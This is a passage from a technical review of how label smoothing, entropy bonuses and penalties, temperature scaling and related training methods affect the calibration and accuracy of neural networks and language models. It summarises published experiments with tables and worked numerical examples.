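| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Most of ResNet-50's additional errors were on sketches, so smoothing left it especially overconfident, relative to its other predictions, on unfamiliar images.

Their repair, *logit normalisation*, needs no retraining. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their overall size, measured by the p-norm (Σ|zᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest value as the confidence score. The value of p is chosen on separate labelled data. With 1,000 classes and p = 5, leading logits of 10 and 8 and zeros elsewhere give a softmax confidence of 0.85 and a normalised score of 0.945. Raising the leading logits to 12 and 10 increases the confidence to 0.88 but lowers the score to 0.935. Normalisation thus lowers the rank of predictions with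 unusually large logits, and in smoothed networks these predictions are more often wrong. It recovered most of the lost performance and made little difference to networks trained without smoothing. The score can be used to rank answers, but it is not a probability and does not by itself show how often they are right.

These results come mainly from experiments on images, chiefly ImageNet and the labelling of pixels in street scenes. The only text experiment used LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a very large smoothing share of 0.6. Smoothing improved accuracy there but again made selective answering worse. The gradient formula also holds for a language model's tokens, although "right" then means matching the training text.

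The gradient argument does not extend to an entropy bonus. The bonus's gradient depends only on the model's probabilities, so it pushes equally on a right and a wrong prediction with the same output distribution. Wang and colleagues' concern about compressed confidence could still apply, although they did not test an entropy bonus either. In Kong and colleagues' text classifiers, the bonus improved the detection of unfamiliar text, which is related to detecting mistakes but not the same task.

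### Comparisons in language models

Few studies of language models compare regularisation with correction after training. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error for label smoothing, but their main results include neither a temperature-scaled baseline nor a measure of discrimination. Fitting a single temperature after training might therefore have achieved much of the same reduction in calibration error.

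Jin and colleagues do include temperature scaling in their multiple-choice tests. When the data for training and fitting came from the same exam collection as the test questions, ECE was:

| Method | Llama 3.1 Tulu | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Label smoothing | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.190 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.213 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.273 |
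| CALM | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling was best in three models and close to the best in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning with the entropy bonus raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do, but the exam questions themselves could account for that gain. Fitting a temperature after this fine-tuning might have kept the accuracy and removed most of the calibration error, but Jin and colleagues do not report that combination. They also do not report AUROC, so their results cannot show whether the bonus helps or harms selective answering.

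*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports both calibration and discrimination, but does not isolate the effect of a regulariser. Temperature scaling corrected the overall calibration of every fine-tuned version of a model called Laya, including one that had been underconfident. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across all the systems in the study. One fine-tuned Laya model gave 896 answers with a confidence of at least 0.97, and 8 of them were wrong. This error rate of under 1% is consistent with good calibration, but a system that cannot tolerate any errors would need another check.

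### The case for regularising during training

In practice, choosing a regulariser's strength requires held-out data, as temperature scaling does, although one argument for regularisation is that it needs none. Wang and colleagues found that the best strength varied between datasets and fell as the amount of training data grew, and that small changes could raise ECE considerably. Jin and colleagues chose their settings by searching for the lowest ECE that kept reasonable accuracy, which also requires labelled answers. Testing each strength requires another training run, while testing another temperature only requires rescaling saved logits. Fitting a temperature also needs little data because it is a single number. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) fits one on a fifth of each dataset, with a minimum of 50 questions.

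Regularisation changes the model's parameters, so it can also affect each input differently, which is an advantage over a single temperature. Label smoothing seems to make poor use of this, because it lowers confidence most where the model is most likely to be right. Losses that use information about correctness are more promising. For example, Krishnan and colleagues' loss raised AUROC on questions about a supplied passage. Correction after training can also vary between inputs, as in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022).

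A regulariser can also improve the answers. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, label smoothing gave a translation model a higher BLEU score than temperature scaling could give an unsmoothed one. But in Jin and colleagues' study, retraining with label smoothing on exam questions lowered average accuracy on five other standard tests by 14 to 16 points, while the entropy bonus caused no such loss.

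The strongest evidence for regularisation concerns changes of domain. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on three language tasks. On new examples from the same source, temperature scaling gave a much lower ECE than label smoothing in all six comparisons. They then tested the models on a different dataset for each task, keeping the original temperature:

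| New dataset | BERT, temperature | BERT, smoothing | RoBERTa, temperature | RoBERTa, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| TwitterPPDB (paraphrases) | 0.072 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| HellaSWAG (sentence continuations) | 0.128 | 0.057 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective in a new domain, but it did better than temperature scaling in only three of the six comparisons, and by a large margin only on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on the original task to 42% on HellaSWAG, so the temperature tuned on the original data was far too low. The best temperature was 1.10 on the original data and 2.77 on HellaSWAG.

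Jin and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. When they trained or fitted on general instructions and tested on exam questions, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.178 to 0.251 in Llama and from 0.058 to 0.095 in Vicuna, but lowered it in the other two models. The entropy bonus gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in every model except OLMo 2, though in Mistral this came with the large loss of accuracy described earlier.

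A regulariser may do better in a new domain only because it makes a model less confident everywhere, which helps when the new questions are harder. RoBERTa's ECE on its original sentence-continuation task was 0.088 with label smoothing and 0.018 without it, so the lower confidence that helped on HellaSWAG probably worsened calibration on the original task. Setting the temperature above its fitted value would have a similar effect without retraining. Neither study compares the two, so it remains unclear whether regularisation makes confidence more reliable in a new domain or only lowers it.

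## Experiments that lower entropy, and entropy terms in reinforcement learning

Some researchers have trained models to lower the entropy of their outputs and found that the models' answers became more accurate. This is compatible with the expectation that an entropy bonus, which rewards higher entropy, should make a model less overconfident. Lowering entropy moves probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones, which improves accuracy when the likely outputs are mostly right, but it also raises the model's confidence in those outputs, including the wrong ones.

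### An entropy penalty for answers that a program can check

Dhanakshirur and colleagues study tasks in which a *verifier*, such as a program that runs test cases, accepts any correct answer. A mathematics problem may have dozens of valid solutions, but the training data usually contains only one. The likelihood loss depends only on the probability of that solution. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if the first gives the remaining probability to other valid solutions and the second gives it to mistakes.

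Their counterexample has three possible answers to every question. Answers 1 and 2 are always right, answer 3 is always wrong, and each training example shows answer 1 or 2 at random. Training can choose between two kinds of model:

| Model | Demonstrated answer | Other right answer | Wrong answer | Likelihood loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Memorising | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.900 |

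Every possible pattern of favourites has a memorising model. If no question appears twice in the training data, one of these models always favours the demonstrated answer and so has the lowest likelihood loss. But it gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time, while the even model is never wrong. Adding new questions does not help, because another memorising model fits those too. With an entropy penalty, the even model has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 1.08. An entropy bonus would increase the memorising model's advantage.

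Ideally, the loss would penalise *support size*, the number of answers with probability above zero. This is 2 for the even model and 3 for the memorising one. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues replace it with (Σpᵢ^a)^(1/(1−a)), which approaches the support size as a approaches 0 and e raised to the entropy as a approaches 1. They prove that this penalty produces a model that is rarely wrong, provided that a shrinks towards 0 and λ grows without limit as the amount of data increases. The proof also assumes finitely many patterns of support and a fixed minimum that every nonzero probability exceeds.

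The theorem gives little support to the paper's actual method, which is ordinary entropy with a fixed λ. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the smallest token probability is extremely small and the theorem would require an unrealistic amount of data. Values of a near 0 also worked badly in practice. In one set of GSM8K tests, a = 0.5, 1 and 2 worked equally well, but a = 0.25 with a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 18.8%.

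For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 mathematics problems or 300 programming tasks. They tested them with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, and by sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best penalty weight for each test:

| Test and model size | Greedy, no penalty | Greedy, best penalty | Sampled, no penalty | Sampled, best penalty |
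|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks), 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH (competition problems), 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at λ = 8, the largest weight tested. On MBPP, greedy accuracy peaked at λ = 1 and fell back to 53.8% at λ = 6. All these gains are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty may partly have protected skills the models already had.

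The counterexample does not explain the greedy results. Both of its models assign their highest probability to a correct answer, so greedy decoding would be 100% accurate with either. In the experiments, the penalty must have changed which tokens were most likely.

The larger gains under sampling fit the theory better, but Dhanakshirur and colleagues point out that sampling from a sharpened model is much like sampling from the original at a lower temperature. In their results, switching the unpenalised model from sampling to greedy decoding gains 10.9 points on GSM8K, 10.5 on MBPP and 5.0 on MATH, compared with gains of 19.0, 10.1 and 9.8 points from the penalty under sampling. Lowering the unpenalised model's temperature could therefore have provided about half of the improvement on the mathematics tests and all of it on MBPP.

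The penalty also stopped helping when they trained the model to give only the final number, without worked reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K was 11.2% with no penalty, at most 12.9% with a mild one, and 5.6% at λ = 8. They conclude that the penalty works only when a problem has many valid solutions. Another possible explanation is that a model answering without reasoning is usually wrong, so concentrating probability on its most probable answer gains little.

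Neither the main text nor the appendices report ECE, AUROC or any other measure of calibration. The two-outcome balance formula for an entropy bonus gives a prediction if its sign is reversed:

q = p − λp(1 − p) logit(p).

A continuation that occurs 70% of the time then gets a probability of 0.81 at λ = 0.5, 0.90 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 4. At λ = 4 the loss also has a second local minimum, at a probability of 0.06, so training that starts close enough to this minimum could end up favouring the less common continuation.

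Exaggerated token probabilities like these don't necessarily mean that the model is overconfident in its answers. In the counterexample, the even model gives each right answer a probability of only 0.5, although each is certain to pass the verifier. Sharpening could reduce this kind of underconfidence. Only a direct measurement could show whether the penalty improved or worsened calibration.

### Entropy minimisation without correct answers

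In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lower entropy without using any correct answers. One version fine-tunes the model to have lower token entropy on text it generated itself. Another uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward, and a third adjusts the logits during generation without any training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement-learning version matched or beat standard methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

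Without correct answers to learn from, this training can only strengthen the model's existing preferences. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it therefore requires a model that already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and whose confidence is related to correctness.

Suppose these conditions hold and a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. Entropy minimisation then moves all the probability to whichever answer already had the higher probability.

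| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 54% | 70% |
| At least one right answer in ten samples | 99.8% | 70% |
| Confidence in the most likely answer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Sampled accuracy improves, greedy accuracy stays the same, and both diversity and calibration get worse. If the model's most probable answer had been correct on only 30 questions, sampled accuracy would have fallen from 46% to 30%.

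Several experiments suggest that the real gains also come largely from existing abilities. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements in mathematics, logic and programming after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example, which is far too little to teach new mathematics. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across several model families and five tests. Some of the largest gains were in Qwen models specialised in mathematics, which often scored near zero before training because they did not follow the instructions.

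Raising entropy can help such models too. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates an earlier finding that an entropy bonus with no reward for right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by roughly 25% on a set of competition problems. If raising and lowering entropy both improve accuracy in closely related models, part of the gain may come from something they share, such as better answer formatting.

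Another method, in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), lowers semantic entropy by rewarding answers that agree in meaning with many other samples. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 33.7% to 51.6%. The method excludes questions with very high or very low semantic entropy, partly because the reward could otherwise train the model to repeat a common wrong answer.

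The risk grows with longer training. The Intuitor method rewards *self-certainty*, the divergence KL(u‖p) from the uniform distribution to the model's own. Label smoothing penalises the same quantity, so Intuitor amounts to label smoothing with the sign reversed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports training runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. This is an extreme calibration failure, although no ECE figure is available to quantify it.

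*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows how such a collapse can develop. A model was trained on the majority answer among its own samples, as if that answer were correct. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped quickly as more of the majority answers were wrong. Leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable, but identifying them requires knowing the correct answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also found that models trained on low-entropy rewards eventually collapsed. Sampling at a higher temperature and using larger batches delayed the collapse. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent it, except when the reward was self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that all these rewards favour distributions in which one token has nearly all the probability. They have no term to stop confidence from rising past accuracy.

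### Why reinforcement learning uses an entropy bonus

In reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus is usually meant to encourage *exploration*, which means trying different answers to find ones that earn a reward. Many recent systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one, for instance 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely.

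If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A right answer with a probability of 5% has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, but a model that has become nearly deterministic will almost never produce it.

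Researchers call this loss of variety *entropy collapse*. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how increasingly similar answers make the advantages less informative until training stalls. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns of both collapse and too much randomness, which weakens the learning signal. In a run on Qwen3-8B, a common remedy for collapse kept entropy up, but performance still levelled off later.

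The right amount of entropy for exploration is therefore whatever keeps training productive, which need not be the amount that makes confidence accurate. The reward itself does not favour accurate confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being right. If it gives that guess a probability of p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Adding an entropy bonus of weight α moves the optimum to

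logit(p) = (2q − 1)/α,

where q is the chance that the best guess is right. For a one-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that the best guess is right | α = 0.002 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A weight of 0.5 gives almost perfect calibration on hard questions but makes the model underconfident on easy ones. A weight of 0.002 leaves the model certain in every case. GRPO rescales the rewards and averages entropy over many tokens, so these weights do not carry over directly to real training. Still, no single weight gives accurate confidence at every level of difficulty.

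*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise argues that overconfidence follows from the structure of the objective. Its proposition is that, without an entropy term, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. This is too strong, because if a question has two correct responses, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 also earns the maximum reward. But the reward doesn't preserve that balance, and random differences during training can easily upset it.

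### Whether the bonus repairs calibration

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using entropy weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses.

Before training, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The negative entropy weight made both changes larger, and the positive weights made them smaller, with 0.002 having the strongest effect. An entropy bonus therefore seems to limit the harm from GRPO.

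However, these results do not establish that the bonus repairs calibration. Flattening a distribution lowers the probabilities of sampled tokens almost by definition, so lower probabilities alone do not show that confidence now matches accuracy. The gap between right and wrong responses is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration, and Jin, Gao and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor an ECE.

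They also tested an adaptive bonus, a hinge version whose weight grows while entropy stays below the threshold. The table compares it with ordinary GRPO and with a version that ignores all tokens with a positive advantage. Average accuracy is the mean over 64 sampled attempts per problem:

| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once | Programming, average accuracy |
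|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

Entropy varied almost fiftyfold between the trained models, but their average accuracy in mathematics varied by less than three points. The models with more entropy solved slightly more problems in at least one attempt. They did worse at programming, which was not part of the training data. Across all runs, the correlation between entropy and programming accuracy was −0.89. The best level of entropy therefore depends on the task, even when accuracy is the only goal.

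Training only on tokens with a zero or positive advantage (last row) reduced entropy to 0.015, the lowest value of any run. This result also helps explain why entropy collapses. The model samples its likely tokens most often, so when an answer earns a reward, training mostly raises probabilities that were already high.

### Calibration after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon Web Services, measured ECE directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 common-sense questions or on 500 messages to classify as safe or unsafe. Confidence was the probability of the final answer token. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over the three model sizes:

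| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA (different source) | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest (different source) | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

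GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on every test, but worse calibration. It still lowered ECE compared with the original models, mainly by getting more answers right. On CommonsenseQA, average confidence was about 0.98 both before and after GRPO.

Two further experiments help explain this extreme confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the original models. The final token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability apparently measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

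For example, a model might reason to answer A in seven of ten attempts and to answer B in the other three, each time giving the final answer token a probability of 0.99. The uncertainty then shows only in the disagreement between attempts. An entropy bonus on the reasoning tokens could just make the wording more varied, while one on the answer token would lower confidence whether the reasoning was good or bad. Yaldiz and colleagues tested neither bonus.

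The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. Reasoning alone could account for much of the difference in confidence. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its performance on the test set, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

The paper's own method applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate loss to the answer token. If the answer is right, the loss trains the model to give it a probability of 1. If it is wrong, the loss trains the model to spread probability evenly over the options. This raises entropy only on mistakes. The method improved AUROC over ordinary GRPO in all six reported comparisons, in one case from 0.567 to 0.779.

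This loss leaves the model overconfident even at its minimum. With K options, an answer that is right with probability q has an average target probability of q + (1 − q)/K. With two options, an answer that is right 80% of the time therefore gets a probability of 0.9. At the 88.9% accuracy in the OpenAI Moderation test, the loss would leave an ECE of at least 0.056, compared with the measured 0.076.

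Correcting confidence after training did better on that test. *Isotonic regression*, which maps confidence to observed accuracy with a non-decreasing function, lowered the average ECE of the ordinary GRPO models from 0.113 to 0.046. Applying it after training with the calibration loss lowered ECE to 0.033. Penalising movement away from the original model made little difference. With the smallest model, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell only from 0.244 to 0.231, as expected when the original model is itself overconfident.

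### Rewards for entropy and confidence together

*Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (Zou, Yao and Khalil, 2025) trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 mathematics problems with an entropy reward, a confidence reward, or both. The model was asked to state its confidence as a number, and the confidence reward was positive for high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The entropy reward penalised *spikes*, tokens with far more entropy than the rest of the response, so it worked in the opposite direction from an entropy bonus.

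| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 0.42 |
| Entropy reward only | 35.0% | 0.31 |
| Confidence reward only | 36.2% | 0.24 |
| Both | 37.0% | 0.19 |

Penalising spikes appeared to improve stated confidence, and the two rewards appeared to work best together. The test had only 100 problems, so the accuracy gain amounts to three more right answers. Zou and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

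The ECE reported for the untrained model is also doubtful. The paper reports an average absolute difference of 0.38 between the model's confidence and the outcomes, and ECE cannot exceed that difference if both are calculated from the same answers. Training also raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 52% to 96%, which may have affected the measured confidence.

The confidence reward does not favour accurate confidence values either. For a stated confidence c and a probability q of being right, the expected reward is (2q − 1)(2c − 1). This is highest at c = 1 if q is 0.6, and at c = 0 if q is 0.4. With a reward based on the Brier score, the expected reward would be highest at c = q.

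Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, use a reward with a similar limitation. They add α × e^(−H) to the reward if the final answer is right and subtract β × e^(−H) if it is wrong, where H is the highest entropy of any calculated number in the solution. With α = β, the expected reward is highest when the model is certain if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and when it is as uncertain as possible if the answer is more likely wrong. This can improve discrimination, but it does not train the model to be 60% confident in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

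Across six mathematics tests, adding this term to the ordinary reward raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points in four models. Using the average entropy instead of the highest did slightly worse than using no entropy term in three of the four. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method reduced the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 from 24% to 15%, and raised the share of right answers above that level from 20% to 32%. The full method also used different data for supervised fine-tuning, so these changes in confidence may not come from the reward.

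*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a calibration reward for the confidence that a model states after reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this version improved it substantially on both familiar and new kinds of questions, and accuracy remained strong. The result supports rewarding accurate confidence directly rather than adjusting entropy to improve it.

### Different changes behind the same entropy

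*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates uncertainty about whether a response will be right from the variety among right responses and the variety among wrong ones. If s is the chance of success, the entropy of whole responses is

H(success or failure) + s × H(right responses) + (1 − s) × H(wrong responses).

Suppose a model succeeds half the time, choosing evenly among 4 right solutions or 16 wrong ones. Two different kinds of training could then lower its entropy by almost exactly the same amount:

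| Model | Success rate | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Fewer failures | 90% | 4 | 16 | 1.85 |
| Less variety | 50% | 1 | 10 | 1.84 |

The first kind of training makes the model much more reliable and preserves every correct solution. The second leaves it as unreliable as before and reduces its correct solutions to one. An entropy bonus would resist both changes about equally, and an entropy penalty would promote both.

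Calibration also depends on the confidence attached to each response. If both trained models assign their final answers a probability of 0.99, as the models in Yaldiz and colleagues' study typically did, the first is overconfident by 9 percentage points and the second by 49.

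## Tests of factual accuracy

A claim that a regulariser reduces *hallucination*, meaning plausible but false statements, can mean three things. The model may make fewer false statements, it may be less confident in the ones it makes, or its confidence may separate them better from true ones. Any of these can change without the others. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, gets 30 wrong and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90:

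| Change | False answers | Average confidence in false answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fewer falsehoods | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Less confident errors | 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Errors easier to detect | 30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model gives its true answers a confidence of 0.95, so a cut-off at 0.92 separates these from every error. ECE and AUROC don't measure the number of falsehoods, so evaluators have to count them separately.

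### Why flattening alone does not remove falsehoods

An entropy bonus preserves the ranking of tokens at the minimum of the loss, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would produce the same text with or without it. The first token is the same, so the context for the second is the same, and so on. If a model ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, flattening the distribution reduces its confidence in the wrong answer but does not correct it.

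Sampling can reduce accuracy further. The balance formula derived earlier gives a token that is always correct a probability of 0.8135 when β = 0.1 and there are 50,001 possible tokens. A program that samples from the full distribution would get every token of a 20-token answer right only 1.6% of the time.

How much truncation helps depends on the method. If the program samples only from the 40 most likely tokens, the 39 wrong ones have a combined probability of about 0.02%, and the chance of a clean answer returns to 99.6%. Another common method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. Each wrong token is so improbable that this set would include about 23,000 of them, and the chance of a clean answer would be 13%.

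Most of these slips would produce nonsense. Believable falsehoods arise when regularisation flattens the probabilities of plausible options. With two options and β = 0.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to an option whose true probability is 0.91, so the error rate of sampled answers rises from 9% to 20%.

A regulariser could still reduce falsehoods by changing what the network learns from limited data, and therefore which answer it ranks first. It could also lower confidence enough for a separate rule to withhold the answer, but a temperature fitted after training can do that too, so only the first possibility needs a training experiment.

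### The nearest experiments

*Distillation* trains a student model towards the probabilities of a larger teacher model. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a remedy for the overconfidence that they attribute to training on a single observed token. They add α times the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's distributions to the likelihood loss, which amounts to training towards a mixture of the observed token and the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives Canberra 0.5 and the other three Australian cities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the text continues with "Canberra", then the target at α = 1 is 0.75 for Canberra and 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625 for the others. Label smoothing would give the three wrong cities equal shares, whereas the teacher's probabilities also reflect which alternatives are plausible.

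They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a set of example instructions and responses, and tested them on summaries of news articles from two collections. One classifier judged whether the article supported the summary. Another estimated the share of supported text from the model's internal attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on the article and how much on its own output. Each cell gives the score in per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and then after distillation with the largest α tested:

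| Student and teacher | Support, CNN/Daily Mail | Support, XSUM | Attention score, CNN/Daily Mail | Attention score, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B from 13B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B from 70B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B from 32B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

The first measure improved in all six comparisons, but the second, an attention score, improved in only three. Many of the changes were no larger than the standard deviation between runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attention score being designed specifically to detect hallucination, while the first measure tends to reward surface similarity. If so, the measure more specific to hallucination gives their method less support.

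Both measures assess whether an output is faithful to a supplied text, not whether it is true of the world. In the published example, the ordinary model responded to an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss with a history of his new club. The distilled model kept to the transfer but said that Strauss had signed for two years, a detail missing from the article. Nguyen and colleagues call this detail a minor refinement, although it counts as unsupported under their own definition.

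The paper's appendix comes closer to measuring world knowledge by testing four small models on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Distillation raised ROUGE-L on TruthfulQA in three models, for example from 25.9 to 27.8 in Pythia-1B, and lowered it from 17.5 to 16.6 in OPT-350M. Scores on HotpotQA rose slightly in all four. However, ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which is a poor test of truth because a false sentence such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" shares five of its six words with the correct one.

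The teacher's knowledge is the main confounding factor. A student that copies a model several times its size may improve because the teacher ranks alternatives well rather than because the training targets are smoother. Shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the unobserved tokens would remove that knowledge while keeping the targets equally flat, but the main comparison has no such control. For Llama 2, the training data also included text written by the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the distilled models' confidence, so their explanation that smoother targets reduced overconfidence remains untested.

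Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, add random noise to the numbers inside some of the network's layers during fine-tuning. The noise is proportional to e raised to the average entropy, so a less certain model receives more of it. Their loss has three parts:

0.5 × likelihood loss + 0.5 × KL(clean‖noisy) + 0.1 × KL(noisy run 1‖noisy run 2)

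The clean distribution comes from a run without noise and has its own temperature. The loss has no entropy bonus, but its last part is close to a variance penalty. When the noise is small, this part is roughly the variance of each token's probability across runs, divided by that probability and summed over the vocabulary.

The training data consisted of 832 simple questions and answers written by the language model Grok 3. The test used 208 similar questions on subjects such as capitals, inventions and diseases, with five sampled answers to each, and Grok 3 judged the answers. The table gives overall scores in per cent. The averages and ranges cover four noise settings for each small model and 13 for Mistral:

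| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise, average | With noise, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 30.2–36.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4–55.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 43.8–54.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 65.6–70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 74.4–78.4 |

On average, noise helped the four smaller models and slightly harmed the largest. Only three of the 13 settings tested on Mistral beat ordinary fine-tuning, the best by 1.2 points, or two or three questions. Khadangi and colleagues highlight a rise from 93.3% to 100% on questions about diseases, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a total of 30 answers, so the gain is probably two answers. Their significance tests compare the noisy models with the models before fine-tuning, so they cannot separate the effect of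 noise from that of fine-tuning.

Grok 3 both generated the data and judged the answers, so the score may partly measure how closely the answers match Grok's own in content and style. Khadangi and colleagues varied the strength and location of the noise but kept the weights of the three loss terms fixed, so the results do not show what the variance-like term contributed.

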